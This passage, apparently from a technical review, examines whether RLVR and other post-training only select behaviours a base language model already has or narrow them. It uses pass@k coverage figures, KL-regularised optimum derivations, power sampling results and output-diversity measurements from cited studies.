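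With these hints, the base model's answers to the open-ended questions had a similarity of 0.33 to the chat model's, compared with 0.34 between the chat model's own answers. On the disputed questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. The comparison favors the base model because it appears to use the closest of five base answers but an average for the chat model. The summary also gives the base model much of the content. Lake and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and say larger ones might behave differently.

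Even at face value, the result supports only the origin and selection claims. It comes from looking for the trained model's answers in the base model, as in Yue and colleagues' perplexity test. Supporting the retention claim would require looking for the base model's answers in the trained model.

### Getting the answers without the training

If RLVR mostly picks out answers that are already likely under the base model, a better way of sampling from the base model should do nearly as well. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. To form what they call a power distribution, they raised the model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled the results to sum to one. An answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

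Lowering the temperature serves a similar purpose but works on one token at a time. Suppose opening A leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and opening B leads to three answers with 20% each. If the power distribution squares the probabilities of whole answers, A gets a weight of 0.16 and B gets 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so A is chosen 57% of the time. If a lower temperature squares the probabilities of the openings, A gets 0.16 and B gets 0.36, so B is chosen 69% of the time. The power distribution favours openings that lead to a high-probability answer.

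Nobody can compute this distribution exactly, because that would mean summing the probabilities of every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it by drafting a stretch of text, picking a random point and rewriting from there. The procedure keeps or rejects the new version based on its probability under the base model, without checking whether the answer is right. With their settings, it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a method that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

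Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO training on mathematics problems. Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as percentages correct on a single attempt, were:

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO training | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

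On MATH500, power sampling closed 87% of the gap between ordinary sampling and GRPO, although low-temperature sampling alone closed 67%. On the programming test, power sampling did better than the GRPO model, which was trained only on mathematics. When Karan and Du allowed many attempts per MATH500 problem, power sampling matched the base model, while the GRPO model did worse.

That last finding supports the claim that the base model already had the answers, but it also shows that a method can favour good answers without losing coverage. Any coverage that RLVR loses is therefore not simply an unavoidable result of selecting.

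Power sampling does less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied it to newer base models with the same power and the same number of rewriting steps. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B solved 10.0% of problems with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with power sampling and 23.1% after RLVR. Part of the shortfall came from the sampling procedure, since the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. But even on MATH-500, where power sampling improved on ordinary sampling, it scored about 8 to 12 points below RLVR.

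Zhang and colleagues had more success with a hybrid. They let the base model write each answer but substituted the RLVR model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, this raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RLVR model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" alone raised it to 13.2%. When they kept that opening but used the base model's own first choice where the two disagreed, the score was only 14.7%.

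RLVR therefore supplied a few decisions that the base model's confidence did not. A defender of the hypothesis can still call this selection, since the base model generated about 96% of the text. But the result makes the small number of changed tokens in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* weaker evidence that ability changed little. The hybrid also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RLVR model, so most of the accuracy gain was possible without the same loss of coverage.

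### What the ideal result of reward training keeps

The defence can be made exact for one common kind of training. In RLHF, and in some versions of RLVR, developers reward good answers and penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the probability of answer y before training and π(y) its probability afterwards, then

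KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / p(y)]

This is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With r(y) as the reward for answer y, training tries to maximise

average reward under π − (1/β) KL(π ‖ p)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. To find the best possible π, define a new distribution

π\*(y) = p(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Putting π\* into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives

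average reward − (1/β) KL(π ‖ p) = (1/β) [log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*)]

Z doesn't depend on π, so the right-hand side is largest when KL(π ‖ π\*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. The ideal result of training is therefore the old distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(β r) and then rescaled. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof in slightly different notation.

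Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and β is 5. Since exp(5) is about 148, the correct answers have a weight of 0.01 × 148 = 1.48, and the wrong ones keep their weight of 0.99. The chance of a correct answer rises to 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or about 60%, although the model has learned no answer that it couldn't already give.

If the base model gives two valid answers equally often and the reward for one is higher by 1, then with the same β the odds shift in its favor by a factor of about 148. If these are the only two answers, the less rewarded one falls from 50% to 0.7%. Ten samples would probably not include it, and a top-p cut-off could remove it.

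The formula never reduces a probability to zero. Anyone who knew the rewards and β could even undo the reweighting and recover the base model's distribution exactly. In this ideal case the retention claim is also true, because no answer has been deleted. But the formula puts no limit on how rare an answer can become, so an answer can be so rare that no user will ever see it.

It also covers Karan and Du's method. If the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the base model, the optimum is p(y) raised to the power 1 + β. The fourth power they use is therefore the optimum, at β = 3, for a model rewarded only for giving answers that were already probable.

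The case that lost coverage is mere selection looks weaker when the formula is applied to RLVR. Correct answers all earn the same reward, so their probabilities all grow by the same factor. Dymetman shows that as the penalty weakens, the ideal distribution approaches the base model with its wrong answers filtered out and its correct answers in their original proportions. Coverage should then rise at every number of attempts, so ideal selection would not explain the loss of problems that the base model could solve.

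### Whether the objective itself causes collapse

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) draws a harsher conclusion from the same formula. Mode collapse means that a model concentrates on one or a few of the good answers available to it. The paper argues that the objective commonly leads to this "even with unlimited compute, high quality data, and perfect optimization", whereas researchers often blame imperfect training.

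Their clearest case is a weak penalty with unequal rewards. They describe a penalty weight of 0.001 (β = 1,000 here) as common. At that setting, a reward difference of only 0.1 multiplies the odds between two answers that started out equally probable by about 10^43. A reward model will rarely score two good poems exactly alike, so the optimal model under this objective writes the higher-scoring one every time.

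*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer keeps some probability. The two papers agree on the mathematics but define collapse differently. GX-Chen and colleagues' definition is more useful, because for someone using the model, a probability of one in 10^43 is no different from zero.

Their other case is less damaging to the defence. When two correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the base model. A 15-to-1 ratio stays 15 to 1, however weak the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every good answer to have a high probability, but the optimal policy doesn't make either answer rarer relative to the other.

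They also offer a remedy that adds a bonus to the reward for good answers that the base model seldom gives. If z is the base model's most probable good answer, every good answer y receives the reward

r(z) + (1/β) log[p(z) / p(y)]

The bonus exactly cancels the higher probability that the base model gives z, so all the good answers end up equally probable. The reported tests, on language models and on models that design molecules, show gains in both quality and diversity.

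If a two-line change to the reward can remove the narrowing among good answers, that narrowing isn't inherent in selection. Selecting some answers does make the others rarer, as the defenders hold, but the developers' choice of reward and penalty determines which answers become rarer and by how much, and the superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't address either.

### Whether any loss could count against the hypothesis

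A hypothesis that fits any amount of narrowing, including none, makes no prediction about narrowing. If a defender counts every response that becomes rarer as one that post-training did not select, no loss could refute the selection claim, because even a total loss would count as very strict selection. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the hypothesis's original wording, which leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" undefined.

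Their own version of the hypothesis is testable, but abilities lost in post-training have no bearing on it. It holds that many difficult tasks need only a short program once the program can use a pretrained model, and they found programs as small as 151 kilobytes that performed strongly on some tasks. This version concerns only the base model, so it would still hold even if a post-trained model forgot half of what it knew.

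Lost abilities can test the selection claim only if its defenders first say which abilities selection should preserve. They could use the ideal optimum as the standard, which implies that RLVR should make every correct answer to a training problem more probable. Yue and colleagues' results contradict this, since pass@256 fell even on the problems their model was trained on, and a KL penalty didn't help. A defender can reply that real training falls short of the optimum because of how models learn from samples, but then the losses are a side effect of training and don't count as evidence for the hypothesis.

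Another candidate is pure sharpening, in which a model's most probable answer becomes more probable but stays the same. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) applies this idea to the finding that post-trained models predict human behaviour worse than base models do. If training had only made the models more deterministic, their most probable answer would be the same as before and should match people's choices at least as often. Pure sharpening is already too strong a claim at the level of individual tokens, because the aligned models in Lin and colleagues' study departed from the base model's most probable token at more than a fifth of positions.

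A fairer test is whether a user can still get the unselected behaviour by asking for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) separate what a model does by default from what it can do when instructed. They fine-tuned three models, including GPT-4.1 mini, on everyday decisions where two values conflict, such as individual autonomy and loyalty to a group. Each model learned to favour one side. If training had only selected a default, the models would still have taken the other side when told to.

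At first they mostly did. As training continued, they became worse at following instructions to choose the opposing side and at recognising which answer expressed it. Their ability to argue for that side in their own words lasted longer but eventually declined too. The training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues don't present it as representative of commercial models, but it does show that a specific selection claim can fail. The retention claim held up better, because brief training on the recognition task alone restored much of the models' ability to take the other side while mostly preserving their new default.

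## The case that only low-probability behaviour is lost

Much of the evidence fits a compromise between critics and defenders. Post-training may preserve the base model's common behaviours and lose mainly its rare ones. The hypothesis would then hold for ordinary competence, such as solving a routine equation, but fail for solutions the base model reached once in a few hundred attempts. Such losses would barely lower pass@1, as the Codex example showed.

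Wu and colleagues found that six RLVR models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, given at least 1,024 attempts per problem, still solved 93% to 99% of the problems their starting models had solved. But we can't tell from these percentages whether the lost problems were ones the starting models had rarely solved. Anyone who argues that only low-probability behaviour is lost also has to explain why training would preserve common solutions and lose rare ones.

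### Why training misses a rare solution

Todd Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a single-author workshop paper, proposes a mechanism based on the small groups of answers, often eight per problem, that GRPO compares. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight contains no correct answer with probability (1 − p)^8. The last column below applies the pass@k formula to the same success rates:

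| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with no correct answer | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% | 40% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 92% |
| 5% | 66.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 43.0% | over 99.9% |

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 256 attempts will probably include a correct answer, but 92.3% of training groups will contain only failures. Those groups give GRPO no training signal. About 7.5% of groups contain exactly one correct answer, and these reinforce the rare solution. The signal from the problem itself is therefore weak, but it doesn't favour the wrong answers.

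On this account, the damage comes from training on other problems. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so updates on easier ones also make its usual opening steps more probable on the hard one. If those steps lead to a wrong answer there, the correct solution becomes rarer, and the next group of sampled answers is even less likely to contain it. The optimum described earlier, which makes every correct answer more probable, assumes that training takes all possible answers into account, but real training uses only eight at a time.

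Todd Zhou simplifies the outcome by assuming a threshold, τ. If the base model's success rate p is at least τ, training makes the model always right on that problem, and otherwise it makes the model always wrong. Pass@k then changes by

(1 − p)^k if p ≥ τ

−[1 − (1 − p)^k] if p < τ

Suppose GRPO raises a problem's success rate to 100% if it starts above a threshold τ, and lowers it to 0 if it starts below. If τ is 10%, a problem that starts at 20% gains 80 points of pass@1 but almost nothing in pass@256, because the model was already almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. A problem that starts at 1% loses 1 point of pass@1 and 92 points of pass@256. Average pass@1 can therefore rise while average pass@256 falls. The paper doesn't prove that GRPO has such a threshold.

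A similar calculation in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) supports the arithmetic. If p is the chance that an answer is correct and each group has g answers, the variance of the scores around the group's average is p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g. In groups of eight, that is about 0.22 when p is 50% and 0.009 when p is 1%. When p is below 8.3%, more than half the groups contain no correct answer, so the model learns nothing from them.

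But training samples more than one group of answers per problem. A model that samples eight answers to a problem in each of 20 passes through the data draws 160, and a solution with a steady 1% chance has an 80% probability of appearing at least once. The mechanism therefore works only if the model becomes overconfident before the solution appears, and Zhou didn't track successive checkpoints to see whether this happens.

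A comparison by Wu and colleagues gives the mechanism some indirect support. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one with SFT, which uses written solutions, and one with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses the model's own attempts. On Minerva, the base model solved 63.2% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 66.9% for the SFT model and 55.1% for the DAPO model. DAPO caused a net loss on four of the six benchmarks, and SFT caused none. However, the written solutions may also have taught the model something new, and Dang and colleagues found that SFT can reduce coverage too.

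### Which problems disappear

If the mechanism is right, losses should be concentrated among problems that the base model solves rarely but not too rarely. To test this, Todd Zhou sorted problems into four classes by how often the base model solved them:

| Class | Base model's success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Solved-easy | above 60% |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% |
| Boundary | about 0.2% to 10% |
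| Out of reach | about 0.2% or less |

The 0.2% limit comes from counting a problem as a boundary problem only if the base model has more than a 40% chance of solving it in 256 attempts. Training can't reduce coverage much on problems the base model almost never solves, and it should make the model more reliable on easy ones.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on Omni-MATH, using three random seeds, and tested it on 3,000 other problems. Pass@256 on boundary problems fell by an average of 39 points. The model found almost no correct solutions to out-of-reach problems. Zhou also tried a safeguard that draws eight answers from the base model for each training problem. If none is correct, training only keeps the model close to the base model on that problem. With this safeguard, boundary pass@256 rose by about 2 points, and pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test set reached 29.0%, compared with 25.1%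 under ordinary GRPO.

These results would be strong support if the figures were consistent. The paper reports that the GRPO model lost an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, but only 201 across all classes. Losing 654 of 3,000 problems should lower pass@256 by about 22 points unless the model gained others, yet overall coverage fell by less than one point.

Some of the averages also match Yue and colleagues' results to the decimal. Both papers report 10.2% and 69.1% for the base model at 1 and 256 attempts. Zhou's GRPO averages after 1,000 steps, 25.1% and 68.3%, are the same as Yue and colleagues' after 150. Separate runs rarely agree so closely, so the mechanism deserves more weight than these measurements until someone repeats the experiment. Even a repeat would be an indirect test, because the model never trained on the 3,000 test problems and the account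 depends on losses on hard training problems carrying over to similar ones.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, provide better evidence on which problems disappear. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, and tested it on Minerva, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. The base model had solved 711 of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts. The trained model failed all 256 attempts on 152 of them:

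| Base model's correct answers out of 256 | Problems later lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61 |
| 2 to 4 | 59 |
| 5 or more | 32 |

About four-fifths of the lost problems were ones the base model had solved in fewer than 2% of its attempts. The compromise predicts this, but chance accounts for part of the pattern. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 256, it has a 37% chance of failing every attempt in a fresh set of 256, even if training changed nothing. Chance is a poorer explanation for the 32 lost problems that the base model had solved at least five times. If the success rate hadn't changed, five successes would all fall in the earlier set of attempts only about 3% of the time.

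### Training after accuracy has levelled off

Yuan and colleagues attribute much of the loss to overtraining, meaning further training on problems that can no longer improve the measure of interest. Between epochs 5 and 20, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%. On new problems, averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench, pass@1 barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

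Their explanation starts from how much a small increase in the success rate p adds to pass@k:

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its coverage (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) rises with p at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k at 256, this rate is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10^−13 when p is one in eight. More training on a problem the model already solves one time in eight therefore adds essentially nothing to coverage, but it still changes the weights used for other problems. By the end of the run, the model got at least seven of eight answers right on 64.3% of the training problems, up from 16.0% at the start.

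One success in eight can be luck, so it doesn't prove that p is one in eight. But Yuan and colleagues tested a prediction that follows from the argument by training only on problems with a particular number of successes. Training only on problems with no correct answers in the group raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

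Under plain GRPO, a model wouldn't improve by practising only problems it has just failed. It can improve in this experiment because every wrong answer gets a negative reward. The model becomes less likely to repeat those answers, and the probability they lose goes to others, some of which may be correct.

A new training method based on the same idea matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks tested, though its pass@1 was about 1 to 2.5 points below that of the best competing method. These results come from one run per method on a 7-billion-parameter model, but they suggest that much of the coverage loss is avoidable. If so, the loss of rare solutions would result from how developers usually run RLVR rather than from post-training itself.

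### Problems gained while others are lost

The same run also produced gains. The base model had failed all 256 attempts on each of 265 problems, and by epoch 2 the trained model had solved 70 of them at least once. By epoch 20, the number had fallen to 38, compared with the 152 losses. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RLVR extends what a model can solve and that the larger losses hide this. But the evidence for lasting gains is weak, since only 3 of the 38 problems had five or more correct answers.

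Even a few solid gains are hard to explain on a pure selection account, in which training only chooses among behaviours the base model already has. The trained model should still be unable to solve problems the base model couldn't. And if training chooses correct answers, it shouldn't make other problems harder to solve. A model that starts solving some problems and stops solving others seems to be changing what it can do.

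A defender can reply that the base model might have solved the new problems with more attempts. If its success rate was 0.1%, it would fail 256 attempts in a row 77% of the time, and training could then have amplified a solution that was already there. This plausibly explains many of the gains. But Wu and colleagues note that a model's output function gives every permitted text some probability, so if any nonzero probability counts as already having a behaviour, nothing a model writes could be new.

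Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, show how training on easy steps can make a hard problem solvable. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 16.8% of the time (0.7^5).

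They tested this with four invented or simplified symbol systems, including one based on knitting instructions. They trained several models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chained problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before this training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60%.

Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, though they accept, citing the LIMA paper, that RLVR may not add new knowledge. But in their five-step example, the original model's 0.24% success rate would give it a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. The origin claim holds if "abilities" means the individual steps, but looks weaker if it means reliably solving the whole problem.

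They explain the losses by arguing that RLVR polarises success rates, pushing them towards 100% on some problems and towards zero on others. Training maximises the average reward, so a large gain on many problems can outweigh a loss on a few. Wu and colleagues' results on a leg-counting puzzle show this polarisation. The RLVR model solved 28% of the problems with one attempt and only 30% with 1,024, while the starting model solved 4% with one attempt and 40% with 1,024. More attempts barely helped the RLVR model because it solved some problems reliably and almost never solved the rest.

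Polarisation fits the combination of gains and losses better than pure selection does. Unlike the compromise, it also implies that the model could get worse at problems it often solved, if that helped the average.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, suggest that losses and gains belong to different stages of training. They analyse how training changes a model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. If the model gives option v a probability of π(v), and A(v) measures how much better than average that option scores, the expected change in its logit is proportional to

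π(v) × [(1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u)]

where the sum covers all the other options. Because of the π(v) at the front, training barely affects an option that the model rarely chooses, however good it is. In the first stage, familiar good options gain at the expense of bad ones. Once the familiar options have nearly all the probability, their growth slows. If the model then happens to try a better but rarer option, that option can start to take probability from them. More training could therefore recover or expand coverage.

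This happens in a toy example with three options, but the rare option earns a higher reward than the familiar one. In RLVR, correct answers normally all earn the same reward, so if the familiar method always works, nothing moves the model towards the rare one. The second stage is more plausible when the rare method is right more often than the familiar one.

Longer training doesn't reliably bring the predicted recovery. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model on OlympiadBench. After 30 steps it had gained 13 problems and lost 22, and after 300 it had gained only 5 and lost 61. Three hundred steps may be too few for the second stage, but a model from ProRL, a method designed for prolonged training, also lost more problems than it gained across Wu and colleagues' benchmarks (163 against 36).

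Small benchmarks make these disputes harder to settle. Yao et al. and Yuan et al. both applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the MATH training set, and both trained models solved 14 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts. But one paper found that the base model also solved 14, while the other found that it solved 16. Whether GRPO reduced coverage therefore depends on which measurement of the base model one uses.

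### The price of a rare solution

Whether a solution counts as lost depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose training lowers the success rate on a problem from 1% to 0.01%. With 256 attempts, the chance of solving it falls from about 92% to 2.5%, and a researcher would probably record the solution as lost. With 25,600 attempts, the chance is about 92% again, so the model can still solve the problem but needs a hundred times as many attempts.

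More generally, to have probability c of at least one success, a user needs

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

attempts. When p is small, this is close to −ln(1 − c) / p, so making a solution a hundred times rarer makes it about a hundred times more expensive to find. If each attempt uses 1,000 tokens, the user in the example now needs about 26 million tokens instead of a quarter of a million.

This makes the line between suppression and removal less clear. Resampling 256 times is a small intervention, but resampling 25,600 times hardly is. For losses of this kind, the increase in the number of attempts needed is more informative than either label.

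Anyone who dismisses losses by assuming unlimited attempts has to judge gains the same way. In the five-step example, training raises the success rate from 0.24% to 16.8%, which cuts the average number of attempts per solution by a factor of 69. If an ability survives a hundredfold increase in the attempts needed, a 69-fold reduction doesn't create one. If the number of attempts is fixed, both the gain and the loss are real.

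Researchers seldom draw enough samples to measure directly how many attempts it takes to recover a lost solution. Wu and colleagues gave each model 8,192 attempts per problem on AIME 2024. The starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems and the RLVR model solved 25. On the problems the RLVR model missed, its success rate is unlikely to be above about 0.04%, so a correct answer would probably take thousands of samples to find. However, the gap between the models may only show that the starting model guessed more widely, because 8,192 random guesses at an AIME problem would almost certainly include the right answer.

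Their perplexity measurements avoid the guessing problem. For problems that only the starting model had solved, they measured each model's perplexity on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 (higher is worse):

| Benchmark | Lost problems, starting model | Lost problems, RLVR model | Problems neither solved, starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 1.82 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.75 |
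| OlympiadBench | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.62 |

The RLVR model predicted solutions to the lost problems worse than the starting model did. On AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, though, it still predicted them much better than the starting model predicted solutions to problems that neither model could solve. This is more consistent with the solutions becoming less probable than with the ability being removed completely. But a good average can hide one very improbable step, so we can't tell from it how much less probable the solutions became.

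### When rare solutions matter

Someone who asks a question once will hardly notice a success rate falling from 1% to 0.01%, but the difference matters for a system that draws many answers and checks each one, such as a program that generates code until it passes a set of tests. Todd Zhou points out that repeated sampling is most useful on boundary problems, because it isn't needed when correct solutions are common and can't help when the model never produces them. The compromise therefore defends the hypothesis for everyday use but concedes the loss of the abilities that make large-scale sampling worthwhile.

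Rare solutions also matter for later training, because a solution that becomes a hundred times rarer in one round is correspondingly harder to reinforce in the next.

High coverage does not show that common abilities remain intact. If the success rate on a problem falls from 50% to 5%, pass@256 stays above 99.99%, although a single attempt is now a tenth as likely to succeed. Pass@256 drops noticeably only when the success rate ends up near or below 1%, and problems that start close to that level are the easiest to push below it. Studies that rely on coverage will therefore mostly find losses of low-probability behaviour, whether or not common abilities have also declined.

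Other measures do show common abilities declining. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had done well, even though they were trained only on single operations. Qwen models mostly avoided this. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that falling pass@k often comes with catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses skills it had already learned.

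In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe an "RLVR tax" that includes models becoming less willing to decline questions, less accurate in their confidence and worse at following instructions. They don't think the tax is inevitable, and similar problems occur with other kinds of post-training. But the tax affects everyday behaviours rather than solutions that turn up once in 500 attempts.

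Some of the lost behaviours may have come from earlier post-training, which can teach a model to follow instructions or decline questions. Most of the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment had already been instruction-tuned. Losing behaviours learned this way counts against the idea that post-training preserves whatever is common, but it isn't direct evidence about what a base model retains.

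The compromise also depends on what counts as a behaviour. A base model is extremely unlikely to write any particular short story, but it may normally write varied ones, so a collapse in that variety could be the loss of a common behaviour. Similarly, Dierking and colleagues' models could usually take the opposing side when told to, until one-sided training weakened that ability. The claim that only low-probability behaviour disappears works best for solutions to individual problems, where researchers can count how often the base model succeeded.

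## Whether the lost variety was error or valid answers

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give less varied answers, because there are more ways to be wrong than to be right. If post-training discards only wrong answers, it is selecting in the way defenders of the hypothesis would hope. If it discards valid ones, the user has lost something. If the base model gave those valid answers often, the loss also counts against the compromise, under which only low-probability behaviour should disappear. A fall in output diversity can therefore support any of the three positions until someone checks whether the discarded answers were valid and how often the base model gave them.

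### Three routes from one base model

The most detailed comparison is *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras at the University of Sheffield. They tested the base version of Olmo 3 7B and 12 versions from three lines of post-training. Olmo 3 7B is an open model whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training.

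The Think models went through SFT on about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other reasoning models, then DPO and RLVR. The Instruct models started from the Think model after SFT and went through a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without written reasoning, then DPO and RLVR. The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

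Karouzos and colleagues gave each model 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics. For most tasks they used 500 prompts and drew 16 answers to each. Their main measure uses a separate model that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then average the distance between every pair of answers, so a score of zero means that all 16 have the same meaning. Averaged over the 15 tasks, the changes at each stage were, as percentages of the base model's diversity:

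| Line of models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

A second measure, the Vendi score, converts the same distances into an effective number of different answers. For K answers, it is

exp(−Σ λ log λ)

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between answers, divided by K. If 16 answers fall into two equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated across them, the eigenvalues are ½ and ½ and the score is 2. If the groups contain 12 and 4 answers, the score is about 1.8, because the smaller group counts for less. Across the 15 tasks, the average fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models.

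The other two measures were less affected. One uses a classifier to check whether pairs of answers support or contradict each other, and it fell on most tasks by varying amounts. The other counts distinct words and phrases, and it often rose. On stories, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for the final Think model, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model used a much wider range of phrases to write much more similar stories, so measuring vocabulary alone would have suggested that training increased diversity.

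The Instruct line also shows that the training data matters. Its starting point had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and the second round of fine-tuning, on broader data, reduced that loss to 38%. But the broader data may have taught the model new ways to answer, so the smaller loss doesn't show that the base model's original variety was still recoverable.

### Turning off the written reasoning

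Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might itself push them towards the same answer each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so that the model answered at once. They conclude that this recovered no diversity and that the loss is therefore in the weights.

Their results support the conclusion for mathematics and code but not for summaries. On GSM8K, the average distance between the final Think model's answers was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it, while accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. When reasoning was removed for summaries of a set of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On one of two sets of news articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model.

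The recovered variety seems to have come mostly from bad summaries. A judge model compared each summary with a reference summary, and the Think model's success rate on the Reddit posts fell from 38.2% with reasoning to 12.5% without it, below the base model's 26.0%. A rise or fall in the diversity score is hard to interpret without knowing the quality of the answers.

### Counting only the correct answers

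Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check. For these, Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance twice, first over all 16 answers and then over the correct ones alone, wherever a model had at least two. If training only removes errors, the first figure should fall and the second should stay the same. The share of the loss that is genuine narrowing is therefore

fall in distance among correct answers ÷ fall in distance among all answers

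They put this share at 83.4% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 57 to 64% on three sets of mathematics problems, 38% on the programming test MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. They don't explain how they averaged over models, and the distances they list give somewhat different shares. For the final Instruct model:

| Test | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Genuine narrowing |
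|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

The largest disagreement is over MBPP. The published 38% matches the share lost to errors in this table, so the two shares may have been swapped. A separate measure also suggests substantial narrowing among correct MBPP programs, whose average structural difference fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in the Instruct model and 0.59 in the Think model.

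The figures at the two extremes are the least reliable. IFEval checks whether an answer obeys a constraint that a program can verify, such as a required format. A dull or muddled answer that obeys the constraint counts as correct, so some of the "valid" variety that disappeared may not have been worth keeping. On HumanEval, the base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems (14%) in 16 attempts. Its figure for correct answers comes from those 23 at most, whereas the Instruct model's comes from nearly the whole test. The two figures therefore cover different sets of problems, and the base model's were probably easy ones with little room for different solutions.

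The mathematics results are the most informative, and they support neither side fully. More than half the lost diversity was among correct answers, which contradicts a defender of the hypothesis who expects training to remove only errors. But the base model's correct answers varied little to begin with. By the Vendi score, its correct answers to a GSM8K problem were equivalent to 1.7 different answers, and the post-trained models' to between 1.3 and 1.6.

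Lake and colleagues attributed most of the diversity lost on advice and opinion questions to models dropping poor answers and combining good ones. Karouzos and colleagues reply that this explanation and the opposing one, that valid answers were lost, are both right, and that how much each explains depends on the task.

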